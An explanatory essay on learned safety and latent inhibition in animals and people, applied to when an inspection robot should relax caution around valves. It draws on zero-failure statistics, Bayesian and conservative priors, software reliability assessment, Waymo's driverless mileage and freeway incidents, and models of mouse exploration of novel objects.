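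The second experiment was a summation test with another 64 rats. The researchers made the rats ill after a salty drink and later offered them the drink either alone or mixed with vanilla or almond. The added flavour reduced the aversion to salt in rats that had previously tasted that flavour with the changing extra flavours.

A robot that learned this way might safely pass a valve while encountering a lot of new equipment. Seeing that valve beside a pipe it already knew to be dangerous could then make the robot less careful, even though the valve doesn't make the pipe safer. A designer can prevent this by not letting the danger estimate for any object fall below zero, where it would offset the estimate for another object.

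### Learned safety and delayed harm

Rats can learn to avoid a taste even if they fall ill hours after drinking. The delay could be as long as 12 hours in an experiment by Smith and Roll, described in *Ingestive Classics*, a series from the Society for the Study of Ingestive Behavior. Longer delays produce weaker aversions, which earlier researchers had attributed to a fading memory of the taste or to interference from other events. Kalat and Rozin (1973), in *"Learned Safety" as a Mechanism in Long-Delay Taste-Aversion Learning in Rats*, argued instead that rats learn during the delay that the taste is safe. They found that drinking a solution just once made rats resistant to learning an aversion to it for at least three weeks. Rats that drank a solution twice before a single poisoning also learned a weaker aversion to it.

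Siegel reported three experiments with a total of 131 rats in *Flavor preexposure and "learned safety"*. One exposure to a flavour slowed later aversion learning. If no illness followed the exposure, the rats also came to prefer the flavour, and this preference persisted over a 24-day period. Paying less attention to a flavour would not obviously make a rat drink more of it, so exposure seems to have changed the flavour's value as well. But the rats might have preferred the flavour only because their neophobia had worn off.

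*A molecular mechanism underlying gustatory memory trace for an association* reports a more recent experiment on the hours after a first taste. Rats tested an hour later were about as averse to the taste as rats that had never tasted it. Those tested after five or eight hours were less averse, although they had not tasted it again. This delay is what we would expect if rats wait to see whether they fall ill, but it could also occur if the memory takes hours to form.

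Some results suggest that the change is temporary. Pearce and Bouton describe an experiment by Best and Gemberling in which a brief drink 3.5 hours before the conditioning trial weakened the aversion, but one 23.5 hours before did not. Wagner's model explains this well, since the elements would have had time to return to inactivity over the longer interval. The finding is hard to reconcile with Kalat and Rozin's three-week result, unless the difference is due to how much the rats drank.

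Whatever the mechanism, a schedule for relaxing caution should allow for delayed harm. If contact with a valve can start a slow leak that takes six hours to show, the robot should wait six hours before counting a visit as a safe exposure. Otherwise it could make several more fast approaches, each apparently justified by the last, before the damage from the first appeared.

### Danger learned but not shown

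Some psychologists think that an animal learns normally that a familiar stimulus signals danger, but that its memory of the safe exposures interferes when it has to respond. Byrom and colleagues cite experiments in support, including some in which presenting the outcome in a different place disrupted latent inhibition.

In *Super-latent inhibition with delayed conditioned taste aversion testing* (2000), rats fell ill after drinking a flavour, and researchers tested their aversion to it either 1 day or 21 days later. Rats that had not tasted the flavour before were about equally averse at both times. With medium or strong illness, however, latent inhibition was larger after 21 days, so the rats that already knew the flavour must have become less averse in the meantime. Their aversion should have stayed the same if the earlier exposure had only reduced what they learned on the day of the illness,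 so the old memory of safety apparently regained influence.

A robot with this fault would be difficult to test because it might slow down properly the day after a leak, pass its inspection, and be driving at full speed again three weeks later with no new evidence that the valve was safe.

Intact learning could also produce a weak response in a simpler way, if the animal averages over its whole history. Byrom and colleagues give an example in which 80 uneventful exposures are followed by 20 with an outcome. The outcome occurs every time in the recent phase but only 20% of the time overall. An animal that combined the two phases would respond weakly without having lost attention or forgotten anything.

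The same arithmetic could keep the robot from slowing down after a leak. After 200 safe visits and one leak, its average is about 0.5% per visit. If the program slows the robot only when the average passes 1%, the robot will continue at full speed even though it recorded the leak correctly. Raising associability would not help here, so the designer would have to give recent events more weight or lower the threshold.

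### Exceptions in rats and doubts about people

Exposure does not always slow learning, even in rats. In *Stimulus preexposure speeds or slows subsequent acquisition of associative learning*, Holland (2017) presented either a tone or a light 80 times to each of 20 rats and then paired both stimuli with sugar water. The rats learned faster about the familiar stimulus when learning was measured by the time they spent with their heads in the food cup, but more slowly when it was measured by their general activity.

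The food-cup result also depended on the test. When both stimuli in the second phase were sounds, or both were lights, the rats learned more slowly about the familiar one. In an experiment with a single noise, exposure slowed food-cup learning when the background was noticeable and sped it up when the background was faint. The activity measure showed slower learning throughout, but Holland points out that it partly records how much rats turn towards a stimulus, so they may have moved less because they had habituated to it. He could not explain all the results with the latent-cause model, in which the animal infers hidden causes behind events, or with any other theory.

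These experiments used sugar water as the outcome, so they don't show that safe exposure can speed up learning about danger. But they are evidence against using any single figure for how much exposure slows learning, because in the same rats, the same exposures slowed learning on one measure and sped it up on another.

The human evidence has a different problem, which is that the distracting tasks in many studies gave people a reason to ignore the familiar stimulus. In one widely used task, participants count how often a certain group of three letters appears, while an irrelevant shape is shown behind the letters. Later, the shape predicts an increase on a score counter. Participants who are slow to notice this may have learned during the counting task that the shape was a distraction, so their slowness may not be due to exposure alone.

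Byrom and colleagues reviewed studies that used 11 different procedures, which may not all measure the same thing. Early reports that latent inhibition was weaker in people with acute schizophrenia encouraged researchers to use the effect in animals as a model of the illness. The difference did not appear in some later studies.

*Inhibitory properties of a latent inhibitor after its compound preexposure* (Liberal, Rodríguez and colleagues, 2025) reports an experiment without a distracting task. The 56 participants played a video game in which they defended a space station. A red light on the control panel came to signal an attack, and players who had learned this charged their weapon before the enemy ship appeared. Seeing the red light alone seven times beforehand slowed learning moderately. Seeing it seven times with a new light each time slowed learning much more, and that group had hardly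 improved after eight attacks.

However, players who had seen only the other lights also learned more slowly at first. Some of the delay therefore came from a general impression that lights on the panel meant nothing, rather than from familiarity with the red one. A second experiment, with 60 participants, used a summation test, in which the red light was added to a yellow light that signalled attacks. Only players who had previously seen the red light with a changing set of other lights responded significantly less to the two lights together than to the yellow light alone. This fits the Hall–Rodríguez theory, but the evidence is modest because the four groups' responses to the combined lights did not differ significantly.

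### When slow learning is reasonable

Prey animals often learn to recognise a predator from a single event. Chivers and colleagues point out that animals that learn so easily must have many opportunities to mistake a harmless species for a dangerous one, and they then waste time and energy avoiding it. If most familiar things are harmless and stay that way, learning about them more slowly prevents many of these mistakes.

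Suppose that one food in ten is toxic, that a toxic food causes illness half the time, and that nothing else causes illness. After an animal has eaten a food safely four times, the probability that the food is toxic falls from 10% to about 0.7%. If the animal then eats it together with a new food and falls ill, the new food is roughly 15 times as likely to be the cause. The animal should therefore learn a lot about the new food and very little about the old one.

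The conclusion depends on each food being permanently toxic or permanently safe. If any food can instead spoil, with the same chance every day regardless of what happened before, then four safe meals are no evidence about today's, and the animal should suspect both foods equally. Sosa and Treviño give the example of a squirrel that has heard wind in the leaves many times. If an attacking bird one day makes the same sound, the squirrel will probably be slow to learn that the sound now matters.

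Slow learning is also a mistake when nothing else could have caused the harm. If the animal in the first example had eaten only the familiar food and then fallen ill, the food would have to be toxic, and the four safe meals would not make that less certain. Safe experience is a good reason to attribute the illness to something else only when there is another possible cause. Low associability slows learning in both cases, because it depends on how familiar the stimulus is, not on whether there is another explanation.

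This distinction is useful for the robot. If an alarm sounds in a room with forty valves, the robot has good reason to suspect the newest valve before one it has passed safely for a year. But if the robot's camera records vapour coming out of the old valve, the year of safe passes is no reason to be slow to learn that the valve is now dangerous.

### Keeping a high learning rate for harm

Suppose the robot slows down whenever its prediction of a leak, V, is above 0.3. Under the smoothed Pearce–Hall rule, one leak slows the robot only if it has made at most two safe visits to that valve. After ten safe visits, it takes three leaks to slow the robot. The designer could instead fix the learning rate for leaks at 0.5, so that one leak raises V from 0 to 0.5 however many safe visits came before. The robot would still drive fast past valves that had never leaked.

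The learning rate for safe visits should be lower. If it were also 0.5, a single safe visit after the leak would halve V to 0.25, and the robot would speed up again at once. If each safe visit removes only 5% of V, the robot makes ten slow visits before V falls below 0.3.

The high learning rate also causes more false alarms. Steam from a neighbouring pipe might look like a leak, and the robot would then make ten slow visits to a harmless valve. If a slow visit takes two minutes longer than a fast one, each false alarm adds 20 minutes. Suppose that nine alarms in ten are false, that they come from different valves, and that a slow approach prevents any damage from a leak. In every ten alarms, the robot with the high learning rate loses three hours to false ones. The robot that follows the Pearce–Hall rule, after ten safe visits to each valve, avoids that loss but drives into at least two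 more leaks before it slows down for the one dangerous valve. The high rate is better if each of those leaks would lose the robot more than an hour and a half.

Better evidence about causes can reduce how much safe exposure slows later learning. The robot could use the full learning rate of 0.5 when its camera shows where the vapour came from, and a lower one when it has only heard an alarm. It could also keep separate predictions for different kinds of harm, since a hundred visits without a burn should not slow its learning about a gas leak. Sosa and Treviño describe an experiment by Killcross and Balleine in which rats that met a stimulus while hungry were later slow to learn that it signalled food, while rats that met it while thirsty were slow to learn that it signalled water. Safe exposure can thus affect learning about one outcome more than another.

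With unequal learning rates, however, V overestimates how often the valve leaks. If a valve leaks on 1% of visits, V will average about 9%, because a leak moves V much more than a safe visit does. This bias is useful for deciding when to slow down, but an operator who reads V as a probability will think the valve is nine times as likely to leak as it is. The robot has to estimate the hazard rate separately, from its full record of visits and leaks.

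## Working out what a run of safe exposures rules out

For most valves, the robot's record of visits contains no leaks. Dividing leaks by visits then gives an estimated hazard rate of zero, whether the robot has made two visits or two thousand. A more useful calculation is how high the hazard rate could be before a leak-free run of that length would be surprising. This calculation should exclude the visits that would have ended safely however dangerous the valve was.

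### Which encounters count as evidence

A safe exposure is evidence against a danger only if the danger would have made harm more likely during that exposure. If dangerous valves vent only when touched, passing a valve a thousand times without touching it doesn't change the probability that it is dangerous.

The effect of a safe exposure is easiest to calculate with odds. The odds of danger are the chance that the valve is dangerous divided by the chance that it is not, so a 10% chance means odds of 1 to 9. Each safe exposure multiplies the odds by this ratio:

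(chance of no harm if the valve is dangerous) ÷ (chance of no harm if it is harmless)

If a dangerous valve vents on half of all contacts and a harmless one never does, each safe contact halves the odds that the valve is dangerous. A pass along the far wall doesn't change the odds, because the pass would be safe with either kind of valve.

Human fear seems to work in a similar way. Lovibond, Mitchell and colleagues (2009), in *Safety behaviours preserve threat beliefs*, taught people to expect an electric shock after certain signals and to press a button that prevented it. They then presented one of the signals repeatedly without any shock, and only some participants could press the button during this phase. In the final test, nobody had the button. Participants who had faced the signal without it showed normal extinction in both their expectation of a shock and their skin conductance, a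 measure of arousal. Those who had been free to press it still expected the shock and reacted strongly, presumably because they had credited the button for the absence of shocks.

*Do safety behaviors preserve threat expectancy?* describes the evidence that such safety behaviours interfere with extinction as inconsistent, and reports two experiments on a possible reason. Some participants used a behaviour that ruled out the threat completely, and others used one that only reduced it. Complete protection prevented extinction in both experiments. It is also the worst case in the odds calculation, because it raises both chances to 1. Partial protection, such as the robot's slow approach, leaves some evidence.

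Salako and Muhammad (2026), in *The Impact of Operational-Data Fidelity when Assessing Safety-Critical Autonomous-Vehicle Software*, describe the same difficulty in a self-driving car whose safety monitor can brake. If the monitor brakes and no accident follows, that does not show that braking was necessary. Engineers have to reconstruct what the car would have done otherwise from the data recorded before it braked, and the answer depends on their model. The robot's engineers could try to work out from the record of a slow approach what would have happened in a fast one, but they would already need to know what makes these valves vent.

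### The arithmetic of zero failures

Suppose each approach to a valve harms the robot with probability p, independently of the others. The chance that n approaches in a row are all safe is then (1 − p)ⁿ. If the valve harms the robot one time in ten, the chance of ten safe approaches in a row is 0.9¹⁰, or about 35%. Ten safe approaches are therefore only weak evidence that a valve isn't very dangerous.

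Statisticians often rule out any value of p, the chance of harm per exposure, that would produce a run of n safe exposures less than 5% of the time. The highest value left, the 95% upper bound, solves (1 − p)ⁿ = 0.05. The natural logarithm of 0.05 is almost exactly −3, and for small p the logarithm of 1 − p is close to −p, so the bound is about 3/n.

| Safe approaches | 95% upper bound on p | 3/n |
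|---|---|---|
| 10 | 26% | 30% |
| 100 | 2.95% | 3% |
| 1,000 | 0.3% | 0.3% |
| 2,995 | 0.1% | 0.1% |

To show that p is below 1 in 1,000, the robot therefore needs about 2,995 safe approaches, which takes more than two and a half years at three a day. If one of the approaches does harm, the number rises to about 4,740.

A 95% bound on the failure rate means that if the true rate were above the bound, the chance of seeing no failures would be at most 5%, as Zhao, Salako and colleagues explain in *Assessing Safety-Critical Systems from Operational Testing* (2020). This is easy to misread as a 95% chance that the rate is below the bound, but the robot would need a prior to claim that.

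The calculation also fails if the contacts are not independent. Suppose a valve vents whenever someone touches it under high pressure, and the pressure is high on one day in a hundred. If a robot touches the valve 20 times a day for 15 days, it collects 300 safe contacts, which would be enough to rule out a hazard rate of 1 in 100 if they were independent. But the pressure varies by day, so the robot has only 15 independent observations, and the chance that none of those days had high pressure is 0.99¹⁵, or 86%. Salako and Muhammad warn of a similar problem in cars, where successive decisions may depend on each other, so that independence is "only approximate, at best".

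### How much the prior matters

The Beta distribution, written Beta(*a*, *b*), is a common prior for a hazard rate. It is roughly equivalent to having already seen *a* harmful visits and *b* safe ones. Its mean is *a*/(*a* + *b*), and each safe visit adds 1 to *b*.

Two robots both start with a best guess of 0.1. The first has a Beta(1, 9) prior, perhaps from a line in a catalogue, and the second has a Beta(10, 90) prior, from a longer record of similar valves. Ten safe visits halve the first robot's estimate to 0.05, the mean of Beta(1, 19), but lower the second's only to 0.091, the mean of Beta(10, 100). To bring its estimate down to 0.01, the first robot needs 90 safe visits in total and the second needs 900.

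Beta(1, 1) is far from a neutral prior for a designer who knows nothing about the valve, even though it treats every hazard rate as equally likely. It gives the robot's first touch of an unknown valve a 50% chance of doing harm, which no plant engineer would believe. After n safe visits, the chance that the next one is safe is (n + 1)/(n + 2). Littlewood and Strigini (1993), in *Validation of Ultra-High Dependability for Software-based Systems*, use this formula to show how little a handful of successful projects proves about a software development method.

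Both priors give zero probability to the valve being completely harmless. For many objects that is the most likely possibility, and including it in the prior changes the robot's decision.

### When relaxing pays

Suppose there is a 10% chance that the new type of valve is dangerous. If it is, a careless approach, made at full speed without stopping short, does harm one time in 100, with a loss of 10,000 units. If it isn't, no approach does harm. A cautious approach loses 1 unit but removes nine-tenths of the risk, so at a dangerous type of valve it does harm once in 1,000 visits.

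Let q be the current chance that the type is dangerous. Caution prevents an average loss of q × 0.01 × 10,000 × 0.9, or 90q units, per visit. It also uses 1 unit per visit, so relaxing is better once q is below 1 in 90. At the start q is 0.1, so caution prevents an average loss of 9 units for each unit it uses.

The odds of danger have to fall from 1:9 to 1:89. Each safe careless approach multiplies them by 0.99, so the robot needs about 228 of them. Each safe cautious approach multiplies the odds by 0.999, so the robot needs about 2,290. If the robot visits valves of this type three times a day, this takes 76 days with careless approaches and a little over two years with cautious ones.

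Caution keeps an agent from gathering the evidence that would justify being less cautious. This may happen to some mice, which stay so far from a new object that they never gather enough evidence to approach it.

Both runs carry the same overall chance of harm. If a type of valve is dangerous, the robot has a 90% chance of coming to harm at some point in either 228 careless approaches or 2,290 cautious ones. That chance has to be high, because a run of safe visits is only informative if a dangerous valve would probably have interrupted it. Allowing for the 10% chance that the type is dangerous, the chance of harm in either run is about 9%. The cautious robot completes ten times as many inspections for the same risk, but loses 1 unit on each.

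The rule of 1 in 90 compares the losses from a single visit and ignores what the robot would learn from it. Suppose the robot drops caution at once and restores it permanently after the first harm. If more than about 990 visits remain, the robot would lose less on average this way than by staying cautious throughout, because it would probably find out early whether it needed to be careful.

No one should accept that risk if the vapour could burn a worker. The plant could instead mount a valve of the same type in a test cell and bump it 228 times with an old camera arm. If the test valve ran at the same temperature and pressure as the real ones, a leak there would provide the same evidence and do far less harm.

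The number of visits also depends heavily on the robot's initial estimate of the danger. If it starts by putting the chance of danger at 50%, it would need about 447 safe careless approaches. The standard 95% test would require 299 to rule out a hazard rate of 1 in 100, regardless of the initial estimate or how severe the harm would be. That is too few when the initial estimate is 50%, and more than the robot needs in the earlier case.

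If the harm were 100 times rarer and 100 times worse, the average saving from caution would still be 90q, so the threshold would still be 1 in 90. But each safe visit would be about a hundredth as informative, and the robot would need about 22,900 careless approaches or 229,000 cautious ones. At three a day, the cautious run would take 209 years. A robot that relies on its own safe visits will therefore stay cautious about rare catastrophes for its whole working life. Safe exposures carry no information at all about some hazards.

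### Learning from warning signs

The robot can escape the trap if dangerous valves give some sign before they do harm. Suppose a dangerous valve hisses on one cautious approach in ten and a harmless valve never does. Each quiet approach then multiplies the odds of danger by about 0.9, and 22 quiet approaches bring them down to the threshold of 1 in 90. The robot can collect this evidence from a distance if it has a microphone and someone has told it what to listen for.

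This works only if all the dangerous valves give the sign. If half of them vent without ever hissing, a long quiet run rules out the ones that hiss but leaves a 5.3% chance that the type is dangerous and silent, almost five times the threshold. The robot would need roughly 1,600 safe cautious approaches to rule out the silent valves, even if it had completely ruled out the hissing ones. A designer who relies on warning signs therefore has to know how often harm comes without one, which usually requires records of past accidents at other plants.

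### What engineers can show before a system enters service

Engineers had to judge the safety of systems that had never failed long before self-driving cars. A common requirement for critical systems in airliners was less than one catastrophic failure in a billion hours. Littlewood and Strigini point out that a fleet of 1,000 aircraft flying for 30 years would still have about a 10% chance of one such failure, so the requirement is less extravagant than it sounds. But it is hard to show that a new system meets it.

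Suppose that a system has run for a time t₀ without failing, and that the assessor has no useful prior knowledge. Littlewood and Strigini show that the chance of its running for a further time t without failing is then:

t₀/(t₀ + t)

When t equals t₀, the probability is one half, so a system that has run for 1,000 hours without a failure has an even chance of lasting another 1,000. An even chance of lasting a billion hours would require a billion hours of testing without a failure, or about 114,000 years.

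Long tests also leave rare faults undiscovered. Littlewood and Strigini cite data from some large software systems in which about a third of the faults each caused an error only once in roughly 5,000 years of running. If testing reveals a fault, the repair may introduce another. They argue that the only way to gain confidence in the repair is to run the software for a long time without a failure caused by the repair. A software update should therefore put at least part of the robot's safe record in doubt.

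Littlewood and Strigini (2011), in *Validation of ultra-high dependability…*, revisited their earlier argument and noted that faster computers let engineers simulate far more operation than before. This still leaves doubt about whether the simulator is realistic and whether its checks would notice a failure. They also rejected the idea that their earlier work had set a fixed numerical limit on what testing can show, because the limit depends on the system and the other evidence available.

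One practical response is to claim safety for only a short period at a time. *Evaluating the Assessment of Software Fault-Freeness* (2014) gives the example of a new airliner type, which might make about 1,000 test flights but, if successful, may eventually make tens of millions of flights. The tests cannot justify confidence in the whole service life, but together with other evidence about the design they may justify confidence in the first six months, when only a few aircraft are flying. If those months pass without a failure, they help to justify confidence in the next six, when the fleet is larger.

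A robot could extend its freedom in the same way, but only slowly if its safe record were its only evidence. By Littlewood and Strigini's formula, 190 hours without harm support a 95% chance of no harm in the next 10 hours. If each stage could add only one-nineteenth of the existing record, the robot would need 14 stages to double its original record. Larger steps would require other evidence that the valve is safe, such as drawings that show a shield over the vent.

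### Planning for the worst prior

Drawings and design reviews rarely give an assessor enough information to choose a whole prior distribution. The assessor may be 90% sure that a system meets its target but have no idea how to spread the remaining 10%. Choosing a distribution for convenience adds beliefs that the assessor doesn't have, and when the data contain no failures, those beliefs can determine the result.

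Conservative Bayesian inference considers every prior that agrees with the little the assessor believes, and uses the one that gives the least favourable answer. Zhao and colleagues applied it to deaths caused by self-driving cars. They supposed that developers were aiming for cars 100 times safer than human drivers, and that an assessor wanted 95% confidence that the cars were at least as safe as humans. The cars must drive 69 million miles without a death if the assessor is already 90% sure that the developers have met their aim, or 476 million if the assessor is only 10% sure.

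The least favourable prior allows only two possibilities. Either the cars exactly meet the developers' aim, or their death rate is just too high to accept, which makes the failure as hard as possible to detect. The robot's prior also allows two possibilities, that the valve is harmless or that it does harm on 1 careless approach in 100. But the 1 in 100 was an assumption, and a conservative assessor would not keep it.

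Suppose the robot has made 228 careless approaches without harm. A valve that does harm on 1 careless approach in 100 would probably have done harm by then, but one that does harm on 1 in 229 would have a 37% chance of having done none. If the original 10% chance of danger referred to a valve with this lower rate, caution would still save about 1.5 units per visit and use up only 1. The robot needs about 354 safe careless approaches, or about 3,540 cautious ones, to be sure that relaxing is the better choice whatever the hazard rate of a dangerous valve.

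The least favourable prior depends on which measure of safety is being assessed. Zhao and colleagues warn that using the worst case for one measure to assess another will give a result that is too optimistic. So the designer should decide whether the robot needs a low average loss or a high chance of getting through the year without harm before looking for the worst case.

### Miles and exposures in Waymo's record

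In 2016, Kalra and Paddock's *Driving to Safety* applied the zero-failure formula to self-driving cars. American drivers were then causing 1.09 deaths per 100 million miles. A company would need 275 million miles without a death to show with 95% confidence that its driverless cars did no worse. A hundred cars driving day and night at 25 miles per hour would take 12.5 years to cover that distance. Google's test fleet had covered about 1.3 million miles at the time. Measuring the death rate itself to within 20% would take about 8.8 billion miles. Kalra and Paddock concluded that companies could not prove the cars safe by test-driving them before release.

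Google's project later became Waymo, which now runs driverless taxis in several American cities. By the end of June 2026, Waymo had driven 271.3 million miles with no human driver, almost the 275 million that had seemed out of reach. It drove most of them after the service had opened to the public, so Kalra and Paddock were right about testing before release. The 275 million miles would also have to be free of deaths, and the roads and software would have to stay much the same throughout.

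The record is good evidence about common crashes. In Waymo's own analysis, its cars were in 82% fewer crashes that caused injury than human drivers would have been, and in 95% fewer that caused serious injury. *Waymo's driverless cars crash less often than people*, from the Insurance Institute for Highway Safety, an independent research body, covers a period with about 50 million driverless miles and also found that the cars did better than people. A single figure for all the miles would hide large differences between cities. According to ABC7 San Francisco's *Study finds lower crash rate for Waymo vehicles in San Francisco* (2026), the institute found that the crash rate was 76% lower than that of human drivers in Phoenix and 71% lower in Los Angeles, but only 35% lower in San Francisco.

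Freeways are a small and recent part of the record. Waymo's cars began carrying the public on them only in November 2025 (James, 2025, *Waymo robotaxis take to the freeway for the first time*). By the following spring, some had driven into highway construction zones. ABC7 San Francisco's *Waymo recalls nearly 3,900 robotaxis to fix freeway work zones glitch* reports at least 13 such cases. Waymo paused its freeway rides in May 2026, filed a recall report in June and resumed them later that year.

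The problem recurred on 5 November, when three Waymo cars entered an active closure on Route 101 south of San Francisco (Potter, *Waymo Is Banned From California Freeways After A Series Of Incidents*). The next day, another tried to pass highway patrol cars that were holding back traffic on Interstate 280. On 11 November, California's Department of Motor Vehicles barred the company's driverless cars from freeways, calling them an "imminent hazard to public safety". Waymo then stopped driverless freeway rides in every state. It had been offering them in five of its operating areas (Aguilar Prieto, 2026, *Waymo pauses all US freeway operations of its self-driving cars*).

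These events do not contradict the injury figures, because cars can drive 270 million miles and only rarely meet a closed freeway lane. The 13 entries would mean a failure rate of 1.3% if the cars met 1,000 closures, but about 1 in 7,700 if they met 100,000. Neither the total mileage nor the freeway mileage shows which is closer to the truth, so Waymo would have to count every closure its cars approached, including those they handled correctly.

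The entries are also useful warning signs. Waymo said the incident on Route 101 involved no collisions or injuries, so a log of injuries alone would have shown an unbroken safe run. The regulator treated the entry itself as the failure, so it could act before anyone was hurt.

The episode also illustrates Littlewood and Strigini's point about repairs. The department said that earlier corrective measures had not stopped the cars from entering construction zones. Closures the cars passed safely before the latest correction are weak evidence that it works. If the count restarts, it will take about 2,995 closures without a mistake to show with 95% confidence that the cars enter fewer than 1 in 1,000.

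Waymo is still testing on freeways with trained specialists behind the wheel. If a specialist takes over before the car reaches the cones, the approach ends safely, but the takeover may be the reason, as with the button in the experiment by Lovibond and colleagues. Engineers should not count the approach as a success unless they can establish that the car would have stopped or changed lanes by itself.

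### How much evidence carries over to a new setting

A safe record may still count in part when conditions change. Aghazadeh-Chakherlou, Khastgir and Zhao (2026), in *Reusing Operational Evidence After Context Changes*, calculated how much a car's record from autumn and winter should count in spring and summer. In their example, the assessor is 90% sure that summer driving is no more dangerous than winter driving. A thousand winter traffic scenarios without a failure then replace only about 120 summer ones. Further winter evidence adds less and less, because it cannot remove the 10% doubt about whether summer driving is more dangerous.

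Zhao and colleagues found that a larger doubt can greatly increase the number of miles required. In the example with 69 million miles, an assessor certain that a second city was no more dangerous could use all the miles from the first and require no more. At 99% certainty, the cars would need about another 19 million miles in the second city. At 80%, they would need about 170 million, more than twice the distance that was enough in the first city. This is partly because the assessor had a strong belief about how safe the cars were in the first city, but for the second had only the comparison.

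The inspection robot should therefore keep a separate count for each kind of hazard. Suppose that in a year it passes valves of the new type 1,095 times without harm. On 40 of those visits its camera arm touched the valve, and on 12 of the 40 the pipe was also under high pressure. If the visits are independent, the zero-failure formula gives these bounds:

| Kind of exposure | Safe exposures | 95% upper bound on the hazard rate |
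|---|---|---|
| Any pass | 1,095 | 0.27% |
| Contact with the arm | 40 | 7.2% |
| Contact under high pressure | 12 | 22% |

The robot has good reason to drive past these valves at full speed, and almost none to relax about touching one under pressure.

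## Pacing the approach: what mice do near a new object

An agent can relax its caution gradually, making short visits first and longer ones later, so that each visit goes only a little beyond what has already proved safe. Many mice do this when an unfamiliar object appears in a place they know. But short visits may not provide enough evidence of safety to justify a longer one. In one closely studied experiment, about a third of the mice never relaxed.

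### Tail behind, then tail exposed

In *Striatal dopamine explains novelty-induced behavioral dynamics and individual variability in threat prediction* (2022), Akiti, Tsutsui-Kimura and colleagues let each mouse explore an empty arena, 60 cm square, for 25 minutes on two consecutive days. They then fixed an object, usually a toy made of large Lego-style blocks, near one corner and put the mouse back for 25 minutes a day. Software tracked the mouse's nose, ears and base of the tail on video. An approach began when the nose or tail came within 7 cm of the object's centre.

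The main analysis covered 26 mice. All of them initially approached the object nose first, kept the tail farther away than the nose, and then retreated, a pattern the researchers call risk assessment. These approaches became rarer with time. Some mice then started to expose their tails, bringing the tail closer to the object than the nose at some point in the visit, while others never did. The differences between mice were stable. Time near the object on the first day correlated with time on the second (0.87) and fourth (0.66), but hardly at all with time in the same corner before the object arrived.

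A second program sorted the video into short, recurring movements. A cautious approach led directly into a cautious retreat 71% of the time, so the mice had probably decided how they would leave before they arrived. A robot could likewise check that its way out is clear before it moves towards a valve.

### Dopamine and the prediction of threat

Akiti and colleagues also studied dopamine, a chemical messenger, in the tail of the striatum, the rear part of a region deep in the brain. Menegas, Babayan and colleagues (2017) had found in *Opposite initialization to novel cues in dopamine signaling* that dopamine activity there is high when a cue is new and then declines by an amount that depends on what the cue predicts.

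In 17 mice, the researchers destroyed the dopamine neurons that project to this area. These mice still began with the tail behind, but later exposed their tails more often than mice that had a sham operation. The researchers measured dopamine release in 15 other mice and found that it rose when the mouse was closest to the object and about to turn back. Mice with larger responses spent less time near the object and took longer to expose their tails. The dopamine probably does more than trigger the retreat, because its level did not differ between cautious and confident approaches once the researchers accounted for how many approaches the mouse had already made. *Dopamine in the tail of the striatum facilitates avoidance in threat–reward conflicts* (Tsutsui-Kimura, Tian and colleagues, 2025) linked the same signal to avoidance in mice pursuing rewards near a moving object.

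Akiti and colleagues explain the behaviour with a model of threat prediction. The mouse starts with a guess about how threatening the object is, which is higher for objects that stand out strongly. At first the mouse predicts the threat only at the object itself. With repeated approaches, it learns to predict the threat earlier, on its way there, so it becomes warier for a time. Because no harm follows, the prediction eventually falls to zero.

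The mouse gets that far only if the prediction stays below a threshold in between, in which case it eventually engages with the object. If the prediction crosses the threshold, the mouse keeps away and has no more encounters from which to learn that the object is harmless, so it can develop a lasting avoidance of something that has never hurt it.

### A hazard that rises during the visit

Shen and Dayan (2025), in *Individual differences in tail risk sensitive exploration using Bayes-adaptive Markov decision processes*, built a different model of the same 26 mice. The 12 mice they called brave switched to exposing their tails and later spent less time near the object. The five intermediate mice also switched, but the time they spent near the object did not fall. The nine timid mice never switched.

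In the model, a mouse leaves a safe nest and approaches the object either cautiously or confidently. It stays for two, three or four turns and then goes home. It believes that a predator may detect it, and that this becomes more likely the longer it stays. A confident approach gives the mouse more information about the object but makes it less likely to escape if the predator comes.

The rising danger is made up of separate parts. Let θ₂ be the chance of detection that comes with the second turn, and θ₃ and θ₄ the additional chances that come with the third and fourth. The hazard for three turns is then:

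h₃ = 1 − (1 − θ₂)(1 − θ₃)

The hazard for four turns has one more factor, (1 − θ₄). The mouse holds a Beta prior for each part, and each time it escapes detection, it adds one safe observation to every part the visit tested. A two-turn visit tests only θ₂, but θ₂ is also part of h₃ and h₄, so a safe short visit makes longer visits look safer too.

A simplified version shows how this produces a graded schedule. Suppose each visit counts as one observation, and the mouse makes the longest visit whose hazard is no more than 0.3. Its prior means are 0.25 for θ₂ and 0.2 for each of the other two. A flexible prior gives the estimate of θ₂ the weight of 4 earlier observations and the other two estimates the weight of 5 each. An inflexible prior has the same means but 25 times the weight. The table gives the hazards for two, three and four turns.

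| Safe visits so far | Flexible prior (2 / 3 / 4 turns) | Inflexible prior (2 / 3 / 4 turns) |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.25 / 0.40 / 0.52 | 0.25 / 0.40 / 0.52 |
| 4 | 0.13 / 0.30 / 0.44 | 0.24 / 0.39 / 0.51 |
| 14 | 0.06 / 0.12 / 0.29 | 0.22 / 0.38 / 0.50 |

Both mice begin with two-turn visits. The flexible mouse moves to three turns after 4 visits and to four turns after 14. The inflexible mouse moves to three turns after 100 visits and to four turns after 329. The two mice started with identical best guesses and neither had a harmful experience, so the whole difference comes from how firmly they held those guesses.

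The priors that Shen and Dayan fitted to the real mice follow a similar pattern. The average hazard for two turns was much the same in every group, at 0.22 for brave mice and 0.28 for timid ones, which would explain why they all began with short, cautious visits. But the timid mice had firmer priors and higher estimates for the later turns.

### A reason to approach that runs down and regrows

Shen and Dayan gave the mouse an exploration bonus, a reward for investigating something that might be useful, because a mouse that cared only about danger would stay in the nest. The bonus comes from a pool that shrinks while the mouse is at the object and finds nothing. If the pool starts at 11 units, each confident turn uses 10% of what is left and each cautious turn uses 8.9%. The pool also regrows by a fixed amount per turn, because the mouse forgets or because the object may have changed.

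The mouse spends only one turn in the nest between visits when the pool is full, but once the pool is depleted, it has to wait until the bonus again outweighs the danger. This explains why the brave mice lost interest after a period of intense exploration, and why the timid mice kept coming back, though less often.

In Akiti and colleagues' model, the mouse stays away because its prediction of threat has risen. In Shen and Dayan's model, the estimate of danger never rises during the experiment, but the reward for approaching falls faster. Someone repairing an overcautious robot would look for a danger estimate that had risen under the first model, or an incentive that had run out under the second.

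### Weighing the worst outcomes

The model's last component is an attitude to risk, represented by conditional value at risk (CVaR), which is the average outcome within the worst fraction, α, of possible outcomes. When α is 1, CVaR is the ordinary average. A lower α makes the agent give more weight to the worst outcomes.

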